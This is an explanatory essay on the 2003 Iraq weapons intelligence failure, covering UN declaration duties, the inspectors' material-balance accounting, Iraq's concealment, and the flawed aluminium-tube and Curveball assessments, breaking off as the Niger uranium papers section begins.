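# The 2003 Iraq weapons intelligence failure and the credibility of later American accusations

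## What Iraq had to declare, what was alleged and what was found

In 2002 and early 2003 the United States government said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and rebuilding a programme to make nuclear ones. It made this case mainly in the United Nations Security Council, which had ordered Iraq to disarm after the Gulf War of 1991. In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with British, Australian and Polish troops and overthrew its president, Saddam Hussein. Search teams that followed the army found a small number of old, abandoned chemical munitions and no revived nuclear programme. In 2005 a commission appointed by President George W. Bush told him that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*.

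Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are together called weapons of mass destruction, or WMD. The Security Council limited Iraq's long-range missiles at the same time, and missiles are the only subject the agencies got broadly right.

### The duty to declare

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April 1991, set the cease-fire terms for the Gulf War, which began after Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. Iraq had to accept the destruction or removal, under international supervision, of all its chemical and biological weapons, the plants that made them and every ballistic missile with a range above 150 kilometres. It also had to give up nuclear weapons work and hand over any material that could be used in a nuclear bomb. Other countries could not resume buying Iraqi oil or other goods until the Council agreed that Iraq had done all this, unless the Council made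 an exception.

The Council required Iraq first to submit, within fifteen days, the "locations, amounts and types" of everything it had on the banned list. A formal list like this, which a state must submit under an agreement or a resolution, is called a declaration.

A declaration can be wrong about the items it lists, or it can omit items. Inspectors can check the listed items by going to the listed places and counting. Omissions are much harder to check for, because undeclared items could be anywhere in the country, or there might be none. In its first declaration, on 18 April 1991, Iraq listed some chemical weapons and 53 long-range missiles, and denied having any biological weapons programme, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*. Eleven months later it disclosed more chemical weapons and another 89 missiles, which inspectors could not have discovered by counting the first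 53.

Iraq also revealed in March 1992 that it had secretly destroyed most of these undeclared items the previous summer. This breached the Council's requirement that destruction be supervised, and it left Iraq with little proof that the weapons were gone. Iraq denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until July 1995, when inspectors confronted it with what the United Nations called "irrefutable evidence". It admitted to having put biological agent into weapons a month later, after the minister who had run the weapons programmes fled to Jordan.

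### The inspectors, their departure and their return

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Council set up for the purpose, checked Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, checked the nuclear programme. UNSCOM had destroyed large quantities of chemical agent and production equipment by June 1994, and in 1996 it supervised the demolition of Al-Hakam, Iraq's main biological weapons plant. Iraq constantly obstructed the inspectors. In 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep them away from trucks carrying nuclear equipment, and later that year they held a team in a car park for four days in a dispute over documents.

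In 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating altogether. UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their staff that December, though people often say that Iraq threw the inspectors out. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, had just reported that Iraq was not keeping its promise to cooperate, and the inspectors left immediately before American and British aircraft began several days of bombing, as the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, recounted at the time. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq did not let it in.

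In September 2002 Bush told the United Nations to enforce its resolutions and strongly implied that the United States would act if it did not. Iraq agreed within days to take inspectors back. On 8 November the Security Council voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) gives its text and background. The Council found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations, offered it a "final opportunity" to comply, and gave it thirty days to produce a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. It warned that false statements or omissions in the declaration, together with any failure to cooperate, would count as a further breach.

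Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, and Iraq handed in its declaration on 7 December. *Disarming Saddam*, the Arms Control Association's chronology of these months, records more than 900 inspections at over 500 sites. The inspectors found no chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. They left on 18 March 2003, and the invasion began the next day.

### What the agencies judged and what the search found

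The American intelligence agencies had committed themselves to a position before the inspectors arrived. In October 2002 they produced a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment that carries more authority than anything else they write. Members of the Senate's intelligence committee had asked for it so that they would have the agencies' agreed view while they debated authorising war. The estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), opened with a set of key judgments, and the case against Iraq rested mainly on four of them.

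Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009 unless it got bomb material from abroad. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and thought the evidence inadequate. On biological weapons, the agencies judged that research, production and weapon-building were all active, mostly on a larger scale than before the Gulf War. They also judged that Iraq had mobile plants that could make as much agent in three to six months as it had made in total before that war. On chemical weapons, they judged that Iraq was again making mustard gas and nerve agents and had probably stocked at least 100 tonnes of agent, possibly as much as 500, though they acknowledged having "little specific information" about this stockpile. They judged that Iraq was also developing a drone, probably to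 spread biological agent. Air Force intelligence disagreed because it thought such a small aircraft was more likely built for reconnaissance.

After the invasion, the United States set up the Iraq Survey Group to investigate Iraq's weapons programmes. At a hearing that the Senate Armed Services Committee published as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005), Senator Carl Levin said the group had some 1,750 staff, who had visited 1,200 suspect sites in fifteen months. Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, later led the group and approved its *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). The table compares the estimate with what investigators learned. Its drone entry is based on a later UNMOVIC analysis, summarised by the Arms Control Association.

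| Subject | The estimate, October 2002 | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq is rebuilding its weapons programme (most agencies) | No attempt to rebuild after 1991; the ability to do so had steadily decayed |
| Biological | All key parts of the programme are active; mobile plants can make agent | No evidence of stocks or of mobile weapons plants |
| Chemical | Production has resumed; stocks are probably at least 100 tonnes, possibly 500 | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of production afterwards |
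| Drones | One type is probably meant to deliver biological agent | "No technical evidence" of drones able to deliver banned weapons |
| Missiles | Iraq is deploying missiles that can fly beyond 150 km | Correct |

The WMD Commission, which Bush had appointed, wrote of the first four in its *Case Study* of Iraq (2005), "These assessments were all wrong." It described the missiles as "just about the only thing" the agencies got right. The inspectors had reached the same conclusion about the missiles before the war, and UNMOVIC (2004) recalled that it had ruled one of the new ones, the Al Samoud-2, illegal in February 2003. The commission called the agencies' missile judgment generally correct but wrong in many of its specifics, in findings that OnTheIssues reprinted under the title *Iraq never had delivery systems to attack US mainland*.

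Some of what the searchers found was evidence against the estimate. American officials had accused Iraq of trying to buy African uranium, but the searchers found a document showing that Iraq had refused an offer of it, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006).

The Iraq Survey Group judged that Saddam Hussein meant to return to chemical weapons once sanctions were gone. It said Iraq's civilian chemical industry could probably have produced mustard gas in quantity within three to six months of an order. Nerve agent would have taken up to two years and needed imported ingredients, which Iraq had made no credible attempt to buy in bulk. There was no written plan for any of this. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a section of the group's report, traced the goal to remarks that Saddam's lieutenants had heard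 from him over the years. Saddam had also encouraged the mistaken belief that he had weapons. According to the Acronym Institute's digest of Duelfer's *Comprehensive Report* (2004), which drew on interviews with Saddam after his capture, he said he kept people guessing about his weapons to deter Iran.

It is reasonably, but not completely, certain that the searchers missed nothing. Iraq owned so much conventional ammunition that the Survey Group could not examine all of it, so it concentrated on the depots most likely to hold chemical weapons. Britain's Iraq Inquiry noted that Duelfer still allowed for a small possibility of remaining weapons. In 2005 the group expected people to keep finding a few decayed chemical weapons from before 1991, but according to the Inquiry, it judged that these posed no militarily significant threat. They would amount to far less than the 500 tonnes of agent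 in the prewar estimate, much of which had supposedly been made in the preceding year.

### A false positive about a state that did cheat

In arms control, a false positive is an accusation of cheating against a state that is not cheating in the way alleged. The accusation against Iraq was a false positive even though Iraq was cheating in other ways. Much of the argument about the war has treated three separate claims about Iraq as one.

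The accusation that Iraq broke its obligations was true. It filed false declarations for years, destroyed weapons without supervision and built missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The Survey Group also learned that Iraq's intelligence service had run secret laboratories from 1991 to 2003 to test chemicals and poisons, some of them on human beings, and had never told the UN about them. There was no dispute at the time that Iraq was in breach. France and Russia opposed the invasion, but both had voted for the resolution that found Iraq in material breach.

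Another claim was that Iraq held stocks of banned weapons. It was central to the American case, and it was false. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that "there is no doubt that Saddam Hussein now has weapons of mass destruction."

Iraq was also alleged to be an imminent threat. In October 2002 Bush warned that it could decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists. Iraq had no stocks of these weapons, but the claim of an imminent threat also went further than the intelligence agencies did when they still believed the stocks existed. *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet*, sent that same month, made public their judgment that Baghdad "for now" appeared to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. The agencies expected that restraint to weaken if Saddam concluded that he could no longer deter an American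 attack. A person could therefore have accepted the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons in full and still denied that the danger was immediate.

The confusion was evident when Duelfer presented his findings to a Senate committee in October 2004. John Warner, the Republican chairman, acknowledged that the Survey Group had found no stockpiles but emphasised Saddam's intentions, his deception of inspectors and what Warner called ongoing research programmes. Levin, the senior Democrat, replied, "We did not go to war because Saddam had future intentions to obtain WMD." Levin had the stronger argument. The intentions were real, but the government had accused Iraq of possessing weapons, and that is the accusation to judge. Warner also overstated the research programmes. The Survey Group had no evidence that the secret laboratories were making chemical or biological weapons agents, though some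 sources told it of plans to make several.

The Council had asked Iraq to declare all its chemical and biological programmes, including any that it claimed were unrelated to weapons. Iraq left out the laboratories, so its declaration of December 2002 was incomplete, but the accusation that Iraq had omitted hundreds of tonnes of chemical agent was false.

A state accused of declaring too little cannot settle the matter by producing something it does not have. Inspectors can search for months and still leave room for doubt, as 1,750 people did in occupied Iraq, with the country open to them. Other governments therefore have to decide largely by how far they trust the accuser's intelligence, most of which they will never see. In 2003 the United States asked for that trust on a claim that its own searches later found to be false. Any state facing a similar charge can now cite Iraq in its defence,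 whether or not it is hiding something.

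## How gaps in Iraq's accounts were read as hidden weapons

UN inspectors could not search the whole of Iraq, so they also checked its declarations by bookkeeping. They added up the weapons Iraq had made or bought, then subtracted those it had used or lost and those it could show it had destroyed. The remainder was what Iraq should still have had, and any part of it that Iraq did not present was "unaccounted for". In the report it wrote after leaving Iraq, UNSCOM (1999) called this comparison a material balance and held Iraq alone responsible for supplying the evidence for both sides of it.

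The method worked well for imported missiles because UNSCOM could check Iraq's declared total of 819 against the foreign supplier's delivery figures and engine serial numbers. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 85 of these missiles in 1991. Inspectors dug up the remains and identified engines from 83 of them, and in November 1997 UNSCOM's members said they were satisfied that 817 of the 819 were accounted for. Inspectors had no such check on chemical weapons. UNSCOM repeatedly asked the companies that had sold Iraq empty bombs and shells, and their governments, for information about the sales, but never got what it needed.

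### A gap of 6,500 bombs

Iraq's chemical bombs were much harder to account for. In *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, said Iraq had declared using 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran. An Iraqi air force document put the number at 13,000. That left 6,500 bombs unaccounted for, which Blix said would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The American estimate of October 2002 had put Iraq's entire chemical stockpile at 500 tonnes at most.

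An UNSCOM inspector had found the document in a safe at air force headquarters in July 1998. Her Iraqi minders took it, and Iraq did not hand it over until more than four years later. UNSCOM thought the document undermined all the later calculations, because if Iraq had dropped fewer bombs on Iran than it declared, it would have had more left in 1991, when the inspectors started counting.

The table shows the whole balance. Most of its figures come from UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document that the inspectors finished two weeks before the invasion.

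| Part of the balance | Number of bombs | How well inspectors could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Made or bought, 1983 to 1990 | Over 30,000 | Poorly: Iraq's evidence was incomplete and suppliers did not help |
| Used in the war with Iran | 19,500 by Iraq's declaration; about 13,000 by the air force document | Poorly: the two Iraqi records disagreed |
| Destroyed under UN supervision | About 12,000, of which some 10,000 were empty | Well: inspectors were present |
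| Destroyed by Iraq alone or in a fire | About 2,450 | Partly: inspectors saw the remains of most of them |

The last three rows add up to about 34,000 if Iraq used 19,500 bombs against Iran, and to about 27,500 if it used 13,000. The opening total of "over 30,000" was too uncertain to show which record was right.

The figure of 6,500 hidden bombs was the difference between two Iraqi accounts of what pilots had dropped some fifteen or more years earlier. Nobody had seen the bombs, and the 1,000-tonne figure was correct only if all of them had existed and been full. Iraq said that an officer had compiled one of the two accounts in 1995 and left out three airbases, whose records were destroyed when the bases were occupied in 1991. UNMOVIC, which had calculated the gap, wrote in March 2003 that it was still reviewing this explanation and wanted to know the officer's name and whereabouts. In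 the same document, it wrote that Iraq's stock of chemical and biological bombs was "presumably eliminated" and that the remaining worry was Iraq's ability to make more.

UNSCOM explained that inspectors could not draw up a balance for biological weapons because neither side of it had a firm basis. Iraq declared that it had made about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it all in 1991, but gave little evidence of the amount and no convincing evidence of the destruction. Blix could only estimate what Iraq might have made. He told the Council that Iraq had failed to declare some 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, enough to make about 5,000 litres of concentrated anthrax. This estimate did not establish whether Iraq had used the medium to make anthrax.

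Blix made a stronger claim about anthrax than about the bombs. He said there were "strong indications" that Iraq had made more anthrax than it declared and had kept some after the supposed date of destruction, and that this anthrax might still exist. Searchers found no evidence of stocks after the invasion.

### How Iraq destroyed its own proof

Iraq largely created the gaps itself. In April 1991, when the Council ordered it to declare everything, Iraq decided to keep back two-thirds of its working long-range missiles, along with many other weapons. Iraqi officials later told the inspectors that they had thought the country's existence was in danger. According to Iraq's account, as UNMOVIC recorded it, Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, ordered his staff in July 1991 to destroy what they had hidden. Iraq said it wanted to be rid of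 items that would "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

The secret destruction prolonged the process by years. Iraqi teams had blown weapons up, melted them in foundries and dumped them in rivers, and Iraq said it had also destroyed most of the paperwork. UNSCOM spent much of 1997 and 1998 trying to reconstruct what they had done. When it dug for missile engine parts, it found far fewer than Iraq's documents listed. Iraq then said it had dug most of the missing parts up again in 1992 and melted them. It presented 91 metal ingots, but only 24 showed any sign of engine parts. Iraq next said it had thrown the missing parts into rivers. All this may have been true, but Iraq changed its account only after an inspection had contradicted the previous one.

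Iraq's accounts of its chemical agents were harder to verify, because inspectors could not confirm the amount destroyed even if an account was honest. Iraq said it had poured 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX onto the ground. Inspectors took samples at the dump sites and found traces of a VX breakdown product and a chemical used to stabilise VX. The samples supported Iraq's claim that it had dumped VX there, but could not show how much.

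After Kamel fled to Jordan in August 1995, Iraq blamed him for the concealment and handed over boxes of weapons documents that it said he had kept on his chicken farm. UNSCOM learned from these documents and from new Iraqi admissions that Iraq had seriously misled it for four years. It had to revise favourable conclusions it had already reported to the Council, most of which it had reached by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. From then on it demanded physical or documentary proof, and it also investigated the concealment. It concluded that Iraq had handed over only selected documents and still had the rest.

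After this, Iraq was hard to believe even when it told the truth. *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNMOVIC's review of the inspections, judged years later that the early lies had made it "almost impossible" for Iraq to produce evidence that would remove all doubt. Iraq also distrusted the inspectors, and accused UNSCOM, UNMOVIC's predecessor, of gathering intelligence for hostile governments. UNMOVIC acknowledged a strong perception that UNSCOM had been under American influence.

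In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned weapons or certify that it had none. UNSCOM refused because the Security Council had made Iraq, which controlled most of the information, responsible for disclosure. UNSCOM was right about the rules, but Iraq's failure to supply evidence did not show that it still had weapons. The American agencies later reasoned as if it did.

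### The declaration of December 2002

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1441 (2002)* made the old gaps in Iraq's accounts possible grounds for war. Its clause on further breaches used the word "and" to join "false statements or omissions" to "failure by Iraq at any time to comply". Read literally, this meant that an incomplete declaration was a further breach only if Iraq also obstructed the inspectors or failed to comply in some other way. The Council was to assess any breach that the inspectors or others reported to it.

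The United States government read the clause more strictly. In an opinion for the vice president's counsel, *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), the Justice Department advised that false statements or omissions would "by themselves" be a further material breach. The opinion is dated 7 December 2002, the day Iraq submitted its declaration, so government lawyers had decided what an omission would mean before anyone in Washington could have read the document. But the United Nations had itself used almost the same words, writing in its press summary of the November vote that any false statement or omission would count as a further breach.

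The declaration ran to about 12,000 pages, and most of it was old. UNMOVIC (2003) found that the biological part was essentially a rearranged version of one from September 1997, while the chemical and missile parts drew mainly on declarations from 1996. The new material was mostly on missiles and biotechnology since 1998. Iraq also said more about what had happened to its ingredients for chemical agents, but did not settle the matter. Blix told the Council that he saw no new evidence that would answer the open questions or reduce their number.

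In February 1999, Iraq gave a UN panel a document with a table that listed growth medium for bacteria. When Iraq resubmitted the document in December 2002, the table was missing and the pages had been renumbered. Blix said the omission appeared to be deliberate. If so, it was a strange choice, because the inspectors already had the original and Iraq gained nothing by leaving the table out. The omission also gave Iraq's accusers a clear example of bad faith.

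In early 2003 the United States and Britain drafted a new resolution, printed by CBS News. It would have had the Council note that Iraq's declaration contained "false statements and omissions" and that Iraq had failed to cooperate fully. The draft thus alleged both parts of the clause, although the Justice Department had advised that either part was enough.

The US government and the inspectors found the declaration inadequate for different reasons. Blix wanted evidence about weapons that Iraq admitted it had owned before 1991. The American agencies had judged in October that Iraq was making chemical and biological weapons again, but Iraq declared that it had done nothing forbidden since the inspectors left in 1998. Anyone who accepted the October estimate had to conclude that the declaration was false, however many documents came with it, and would have been satisfied only if Iraq had admitted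 to weapons it did not have.

### What "unaccounted for" meant

Blix warned the Council against reading the open questions as a list of hidden weapons. He said in his January update that UNSCOM's report and that of the 1999 UN panel "do not contend that weapons of mass destruction remain in Iraq", though they did not exclude it. They recorded missing evidence and inconsistencies. UNMOVIC presumed neither that Iraq had banned weapons nor that it had none. A bomb that Iraq could not account for might be in a bunker, might have been destroyed without a record, or might never have existed and been listed by a clerk's mistake.

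Iraq had few ways of showing which of these was true. UNMOVIC listed the steps Iraq could take on each open question, partly to protect Iraq from ever-changing demands. For the chemical bombs, Iraq could hand over any that remained or provide verifiable evidence that it had destroyed them, but it had ruined most of that evidence in 1991.

In February 2003 Iraq resumed digging at a firing range where it said it had blown up bombs filled with biological agents. By 3 March its teams had unearthed eight complete bombs, 94 base plates and more than 250 fragments. UNMOVIC doubted that this would settle anything, because the base plates of the biological bombs were indistinguishable from those of a chemical version, and nobody outside Iraq knew how many of either Iraq had made. Iraq's own figure had risen from 1,200 to 1,550 during the 1990s. In its later review UNMOVIC conceded that proving a negative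 is "a mission impossible" for many inspected countries.

Blix was not persuaded that Iraq had done all it could. He argued that a government that had run large weapons programmes should still have had budgets, import papers and production reports, and that if the papers were gone, it could at least have produced the people. Iraq gave UNMOVIC about 400 names of people who had worked on its chemical, biological and missile programmes, and later some 80 more, but UNSCOM had known of over 3,500. UNMOVIC asked eleven people in Baghdad for private interviews, and by late January all eleven had insisted on speaking at a government office or with an Iraqi official present. They may have been afraid of the consequences of speaking alone, but Iraq was in effect withholding the testimony that might have helped it most.

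The questions were still open when the war began. Inspectors could not learn what had happened to a bomb in 1991 by visiting an empty building. At the end of May 2003, UNMOVIC reported that neither inspections nor Iraqi documents had shortened its list of unresolved issues, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

### Why Iraq behaved as if it had something to hide

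In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, argues that Iraq's leaders faced a dilemma between 1991 and 2003. In her account, revealing more about their past weapons made the UN Security Council less likely to lift sanctions, but denying everything would also keep the sanctions in place. She drew on new Iraqi sources that record disagreements inside the government over what to disclose and what to deny.

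The events of 1995 fit her argument well. Iraq made its largest disclosures that year, and UNSCOM responded by withdrawing its earlier favourable findings and searching harder. UNSCOM had good reason to do so, but Iraqi officials could easily have concluded that honesty brought more inspections. They often complained that the inspectors would want more whatever Iraq did. The dilemma does less to explain why Iraq submitted such a thin declaration in December 2002, when denial risked invasion and not only sanctions. By then its leaders may have believed that no admission would save them, or that they had nothing left to admit.

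Saddam's own, better-known explanation was that he kept people guessing to deter Iran. His fear of Iran is well documented. The Iraq Survey Group reported that all senior Iraqi officials regarded Iran as the country's principal enemy, and that Iran was the main reason Saddam wanted to rebuild his weapons. Many Iraqis believed that chemical weapons had saved them in the 1980s war with Iran.

But Saddam's reasons for wanting weapons do not show that he was bluffing about having them. The evidence for a bluff comes mostly from what he said after his capture, when he had good reason to present his conduct as a strategy. Iraq kept publicly telling the United Nations that it had no banned weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a bluff. The Survey Group thought Iraq had refrained from making new chemical weapons because it wanted sanctions lifted or feared an attack if anyone found the weapons.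 A government with those priorities had more to gain from being believed than from being doubted. Fear of Iran may have made Saddam reluctant to show weakness too openly, but it cannot be the whole explanation.

There is also good evidence of disorder inside the regime. Braut-Hegghammer points to principal-agent problems, in which leaders cannot be sure that their subordinates will obey or report truthfully. Saddam ordered full cooperation with the inspectors in August 1995, but Iraqi officials went on acting as if they had something to hide, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar notice from Harvard's Belfer Center. Later that year, the government told people they could hand in forbidden missile parts anonymously, and more than a dozen missile-guidance gyroscopes turned up. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that one engineer had kept a set at home as a "souvenir".

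In some cases Iraq's leaders do not seem to have known what was left. Iraq said it had overlooked the empty chemical warheads that UNMOVIC found in a bunker shortly before the war, and it soon reported finding four more. Duelfer of the Iraq Survey Group gave a similar explanation for the old chemical munitions that American troops found after the invasion. "Saddam didn't know he had it," he told The Intercept for *Twelve Years Later, U.S. Media Still Can't Get Iraqi WMD Story Right* (2015). A government that did not know what it had could not have filed a complete declaration even if it had wanted to.

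Disorder also gave Iraq a convenient excuse. After Kamel fled, Iraq blamed him for most of the concealment. UNSCOM traced a number of violations to decisions at the highest levels of government, and noted that Kamel had held several of the top posts at the time. Deliberate deceit explains most of what Iraq did before 1995. Confusion and fear of making further admissions are more convincing explanations for the later years, when Iraq had little left to hide.

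### Which suspicions were reasonable

Governments had good grounds to distrust Iraq in 2002, because its account was false or incomplete in places where inspectors could test it. Iraq had said, for instance, that it lost 550 artillery shells of mustard gas after the Gulf War, and that the gas would have decayed long ago. Inspectors then recovered a dozen other shells and found the mustard 94 to 97 per cent pure after seven years. Iraq also denied ever putting VX into weapons, but laboratories detected chemicals left by nerve agents, VX in particular, on the remains of missile warheads.

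It was also reasonable to want the inspectors back. The UN panel of 1999 concluded that "the bulk" of Iraq's banned programmes was gone but, according to the Arms Control Association, also warned that Iraq might revive them if inspectors stayed away. The inspectors were away for almost four years. In 2002 a careful analyst could have thought it quite possible that Iraq had some old chemical shells or a little anthrax, and that it had since started new work.

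The material balance could not support the claim that Iraq had a large and growing stockpile. Its gaps concerned weapons from before 1991, and most were differences between unreliable records. A missing bomb from the war with Iran, for example, was not evidence of the recent production alleged in the October estimate.

The nuclear accusation relied even less on gaps in Iraq's accounts. The IAEA (2003) recalled that in December 1998 there had been "no unresolved disarmament issues" in its field. It had removed all known material that Iraq could have used in a bomb, though it cautioned that it could not be completely certain that nothing was hidden. In 2002, most American agencies based their judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme on newer evidence, particularly what Iraq had been trying to buy abroad.

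## How the agencies reached the wrong judgments

Of Iraq's purchases, aluminium tubes alarmed the agencies most. According to the WMD Commission, at the end of 2000 the agencies had seen no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme. Early in 2001 they learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength tubes from Hong Kong, according to The New York Times. By October 2002 most of the agencies regarded the tubes as "compelling evidence" that the programme had restarted.

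The case against Iraq also drew on an Iraqi asylum seeker's account of mobile biological weapons plants, documents about a uranium sale by Niger, and satellite images of tanker trucks. The account and the documents were fabricated. The aluminum tubes and the trucks were real, but analysts misjudged their purpose.

### The aluminium tubes

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it, as a gas, inside a tube called a rotor. The rotor has to be strong and precisely made. The tubes Iraq wanted were of a very hard alloy, and Iraq had set tight limits on variation in their size. The agencies obtained samples from a shipment intercepted on its way to Iraq, and the CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely rotors. The CIA became more confident when the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists in conventional weapons, thought the tubes would make poor rocket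 bodies.

The Department of Energy, which employs most of the government's nuclear experts, disagreed. It accepted that Iraq could make rotors from the tubes, but thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to work well. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which examined the tubes for the CIA, also found them far from ideal. Iraq's prototype centrifuge from before the Gulf War could separate four to five times as much uranium as one made from these tubes. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. The Energy Department thought the tubes were for an Iraqi rocket launcher, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

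The analysts who thought the tubes were for rockets were right, and the evidence had been available since 1996, when Iraq declared to the IAEA that it used the same alloy in its 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes it was now trying to buy had exactly the same dimensions as the ones in those rockets, including wall thickness. The Energy Department had published the dimensions in August 2001, but the Army centre's two main rocket analysts told the commission that they had not received this report and did not know the dimensions when they judged the walls too thick for a rocket. The centre had also called Iraq's precision requirements excessive without knowing what comparable American rockets required.

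Iraq had copied its rocket from an Italian one, and a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Italian specifications to check what the tubes were for. In early September 2002 the agency refused, on the grounds that it had already judged them to be for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes' strength without inviting the Energy Department. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) quotes a CIA analyst's later explanation: "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove." When contractors' tests in January 2003 suggested that the tubes were too weak for centrifuges, the CIA questioned their method, and the contractors issued a correction that favoured the CIA's view.

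Analysts even treated the price as suspicious. In the October estimate, they cited payments of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign that Iraq gave the purchase high priority. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a similar tube made to looser tolerances.

The estimate recorded dissents about the tubes from both the Energy Department and the State Department's bureau, but only the bureau rejected the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department accepted that conclusion based on other evidence, including reports that Iraq was looking for uranium in Africa. The commission called this position flawed because there was very little evidence apart from the tubes.

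IAEA inspectors investigated the tubes when they returned to Iraq. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) recalls that in March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council there was no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The CIA rejected the inspectors' analysis and suggested that Iraq was fooling them.

Iraq's demand for such precise tubes for a simple rocket reasonably raised questions. Iraqis told the Iraq Survey Group that the rockets had been inaccurate, and that engineers under pressure for quick results had tightened the specifications in the hope of improving them. This explanation is plausible, but it does not fully fit the evidence, since Iraq was also accepting cruder, locally made tubes for the same rockets in the last months before the war. The group blamed bureaucratic inefficiency and fear of senior officials. It also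 found that Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, which would have suited centrifuges better, and was using them in its rocket programme.

### Curveball

"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who had gone to Germany. He said that Iraq had been making biological agents in mobile plants and that he had worked on the project. The commission calls the agency that handled him only a "foreign service", but *Powell's Unsound German Sources* (Wendler 2004) identified it as the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence agency.

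The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned the Iraqi defector known as Curveball and passed the results to the Defense Department's human intelligence service, which sent almost 100 of his reports to the other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying he would refuse to talk to them. Before his reports arrived, the agencies had judged that Iraq could have biological weapons. In October 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that it had them, mainly because of his claims about mobile plants for making them.

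Nobody had properly vetted Curveball. The Defense Department service that passed on his reports saw itself as a "conduit" and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. The analysts could check that his story was technically possible and consistent, but they could not find out whether he had ever worked on the weapons programme he described. They called him "credible" in the estimate, apparently meaning only that what he described could work. Readers outside the agencies would naturally have thought it meant more.

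The commission traced a series of warnings about him:

| When | Warning | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | An American who met him noticed a hangover and excellent English, though the Germans had said he spoke none | CIA weapons analysts heard informally; CIA supervisors got it in writing in February 2003 |
| Early 2001 | The Germans called him "out of control" and could not find him | The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies |
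| 2001 | Satellite images showed a wall across the route that he said the mobile plants took | Analysts set it aside |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service saw signs typical of a fabricator, though it tended to believe much of his reporting | CIA analysts kept their confidence in him |
| Autumn 2002 | A German official privately told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator | Accounts differ on how far up the CIA it went |
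| January 2003 | A CIA station abroad reported that nobody had been able to verify his information | It went to CIA headquarters |

The German official added that his service would deny all this if asked, to avoid embarrassment. The division chief passed the warning on but thought it "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. At a meeting in December 2002, one of his officers argued that Curveball's accurate details proved only that he had been to certain places. A CIA weapons analyst defended Curveball just as strongly. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst and wrote in a summary that the agencies had found Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review".

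The division chief said he warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, and its director, George Tenet, before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the story at the United Nations. McLaughlin did not remember any such warning, and Tenet said Curveball had not come up. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form. It found no evidence that anyone had told Powell.

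Three other sources each gave one report that seemed to support Curveball. One had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group. The Defense Department's service announced in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but it did not withdraw his report. Analysts began using the report again two months later, and it went into the October estimate. Another of the three took back his story in 2003.

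In 2003 investigators in Iraq learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said his office had started the secret programme. He had also claimed to be present at a 1998 accident that killed twelve workers, but travel records showed he was abroad at the time. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agency withdrew his reports that May, more than a year after the invasion. Wendler repeated press reports that Curveball was the brother of an aide to the leader of the Iraqi National Congress, but the commission found no evidence that the group had directed him. The CIA thought he had lied to get asylum.

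### The Niger papers

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a sale of uranium by Niger, in West Africa. According to one, Niger had agreed in July 2000 to supply Iraq with 500 tons of yellowcake, lightly processed uranium ore. The service said it was giving the "verbatim text" of the agreement.

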